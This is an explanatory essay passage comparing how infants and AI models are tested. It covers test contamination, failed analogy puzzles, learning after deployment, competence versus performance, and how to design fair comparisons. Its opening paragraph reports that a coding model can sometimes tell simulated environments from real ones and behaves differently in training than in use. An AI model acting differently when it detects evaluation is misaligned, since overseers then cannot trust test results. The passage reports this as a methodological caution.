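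Most of these tests take place in simulation, where a machine may behave differently. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who works on the Composer programming model, says that the model can sometimes distinguish a fake environment from a real one and that it behaves differently in training than in real use. Thousands of simulated trials therefore give precise results for the simulation, but the observer still needs some trials in normal use.

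The engineer can also look inside the network, and may find an ability that its behaviour conceals. Millière and Rathkopf describe small networks that learned a kind of addition in which numbers wrap around, like the hours on a clock. Even after a network had developed a general method, answers it had memorised earlier could interfere and keep its test scores low until further training removed those answers. A researcher who had only the scores would have concluded that the network had not yet learned to add. A researcher studying an infant could only suspect such a hidden ability. As with probes, though, what the engineer finds may contribute little to the network's behaviour.

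### When the training contains the test

Unlike a five-month-old, a language model may well have been trained on descriptions of the drawbridge experiment. Its training text can include a test, the correct answers and years of discussion about them. Mitchell adds that even a model that has not seen the exact question may be able to piece together an answer from similar ones. Passing a published test is therefore weaker evidence of the ability it was designed to measure than passing new variations of the test, and is weak evidence overall.

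A failed test can be hard to interpret, however. One puzzle asks how to change "pqrs" if "abc" changes to "abd". GPT-3 matched or surpassed people on many puzzles of this kind. When Martha Lewis and Mitchell rearranged the alphabet, people did about as well as before, but GPT-3 and the later GPT models tested did substantially worse. Mitchell concludes that the models reasoned by analogy less robustly than people did.

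Webb, Holyoak and Lu, who had reported the original result, replied that the new puzzles require counting positions in the unfamiliar alphabet. This is easy for a person who can see the alphabet, but language models were bad at it without a tool such as a program that runs code. The scores alone don't show whether counting was the obstacle. If the models do as well as people once they have a tool for counting, then it was. If they still do worse, Mitchell's interpretation becomes more likely. Newer models may solve these puzzles, but a similar question arises whenever a machine fails a variation that people find easy.

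### Do deployed machines learn?

Infants change between tests, and sometimes they lose abilities. Dupoux and colleagues cite a finding that 6-month-olds can tell monkey faces apart as well as human ones, but by 9 months they have specialised in human faces. In March 2026, Dupoux and colleagues contrasted this constant learning with AI models, which they said learn "essentially nothing" after deployment. If circumstances change, human experts have to build a new model with new data.

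This is true of large chatbots in a narrow sense. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that a leading model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training, stay fixed once it is in use. A chatbot that seems to remember its user is drawing on a separate database. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, developers may use feedback from users to train a new version, but only in a separate phase.

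That separation is becoming less clear. Cursor described training its model Composer on interactions with real users and producing a new version every five hours. Daily Dose of Data Science dates this description to March 2026, the month Dupoux and colleagues published their paper. In June, Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) reported that MVTec had added a feature to its machine-vision software for adapting to changes in a factory.

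In *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, Feuerriegel (2026) tested continual learning, in which a model learns from new data without losing what it learned before. The test used five years of Bosch maintenance data covering 25 product configurations. Continual learning reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with other approaches, such as using a separate model for each configuration.

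The claim that deployed AI learns "essentially nothing" is therefore too strong in general. Whether it holds for a particular system also depends on what counts as learning. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* counts saved memories and instructions that a system revises for itself, as well as changes to the weights. But these examples do not refute Dupoux and colleagues' broader complaint that people still do much of the work of learning for the machine. Cursor's engineers, for instance, built the process that turns users' reactions into rewards.

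A result from a fixed model remains valid until someone changes the model or what it has stored. If a model changes every few hours, the observer has to note the version and test again, much as a researcher would not assume that a 9-month-old still responds as it did at 6 months.

### Performance and competence

Linguists distinguish competence, what someone knows, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a slip but still knows the verb. Firestone applies the distinction to infants, who drop their toys without seeming to expect them to fall, but look longer at an object that floats in midair. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the capacity to meet a standard under fair testing conditions, to avoid assuming that machines have knowledge in the human sense.

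An observer can wrongly credit a machine with feelings or understanding. Mitchell shows photographs of a baby, a monkey and a robot that all appear to be smiling. The baby is probably happy, but in monkeys the expression signals terror, and the robot is running a program. In the study with coloured grids, the AI models also had to state the rule. When they produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Someone who checked only the grids would have overestimated how often the models had found the intended rule. The stated rules almost always fitted the grids the models produced, but this does not prove that the models used those rules.

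The opposite mistake is to deny a machine an ability because it does not show it in a human way. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this "anthropodenial", a term from the primatologist Frans de Waal. A robot without an arm would fail Piaget's search test even if it kept perfect track of the hidden toy. Hu and Frank found a similar problem with small language models that were asked which of two sentences was better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". The models often did better when the researchers instead compared the probabilities the models assigned to each sentence.

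People may also have had more help than the models. In one comparison, people outperformed language models on sentences with several nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none. When Lampinen gave the models a few examples, they did at least as well as the people. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes a related bias called "anthropofabulation", judging other systems against an exaggerated idea of what humans can do. Firestone notes that a small child would probably score low on a popular measure of how "brain-like" a machine is.

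Someone who believes in a machine's ability can misuse the distinction by blaming every failure on some new obstacle. To prevent this, researchers can name the obstacle, remove it and test again. For example, chimpanzees raised near people do not learn to speak, but their vocal tract could be the reason. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which is much better evidence than the failure to speak that he lacked the ability.

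Firestone thought image classifiers had a limitation of this kind. Nine networks could learn to tell whether two shapes touched, but performed at or near chance when judging whether the shapes were the same. Neither unequal senses nor a restricted choice of answers seemed to explain the failure. The networks passed information in one direction only, and researchers suspected that such tasks required feedback connections. Funke and colleagues later reported that networks might not need feedback for visual reasoning. A failure that persists under fair testing is therefore good evidence about the networks tested, but weaker evidence about other networks of the same general type.

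For someone who works beside a robot, the robot's performance may matter more than its competence. A robot that does not stop for a person is unsafe even if it encodes the person's position.

### Comparing without a shared mechanism

Comparing an infant with a machine can be useful even if the two work differently. *CogGym* (2026) asks how the responses of models and people are alike and where they systematically differ, which researchers can study without first settling how either works. In Millière and Rathkopf's example, a language model that has learned a general method of addition different from the human one can still add. They call the refusal to accept this "mechanistic chauvinism", and suggest using human abilities as a starting point for investigation, not as a requirement. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) expects machines to have some cognitive processes that humans lack.

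What researchers need to match depends on the question. To find out whether a learner uses the position of a hidden box to predict where a car will go, they should make sure that:

- the learner receives the information about the box through its own senses
- no other cue, such as the car's visible movement, gives the answer away
- the learner has had a chance to find out how cars and boxes normally behave
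- it can make some response that depends on its prediction, and has a reason to make it.

The response itself can differ. An infant might look longer, a network might produce a larger prediction error, and a robot might reach for the place where it expects the car. Researchers need separate evidence for each linking hypothesis, the assumption that connects a response to the process it is taken to reveal. *Just aware enough* (2026) recommends choosing tasks that suit the system and its environment, and judging abilities rather than success on a single task. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) points out that a machine's instructions, tools and memory can alter how it appears, so researchers have to keep these constant or report them.

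A fair comparison sometimes requires different materials. People can recognise an object from a small piece of a photograph, but below a certain size their accuracy drops sharply. Image classifiers tested on pieces selected in experiments with people seemed to get worse only gradually, which suggested a basic difference in how they recognise things. When another team used pieces selected for the classifiers, the classifiers' accuracy dropped just as sharply. People and classifiers still differed in which pieces were useful to them.

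Researchers can also restrict people to a machine's options. Some images look like meaningless patterns to people, but classifiers label them as familiar objects, such as crossword puzzles. When Zhou and Firestone asked people to choose from labels available to the classifier, the participants agreed with it more often than chance would predict. The classifier's answers had seemed strange partly because it had no "none of these" option.

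If an infant and a robot both pass a well-matched test with the car and the box, the observer can conclude that both used the position of the box under those conditions, but cannot assume that they will respond alike under other conditions without knowing the mechanisms. The infant may expect solid things to block one another, while the robot may have learned that cars stop whenever a box is on the track. Testing both with the box with a hole that Schlesinger and Casey proposed would distinguish these possibilities.
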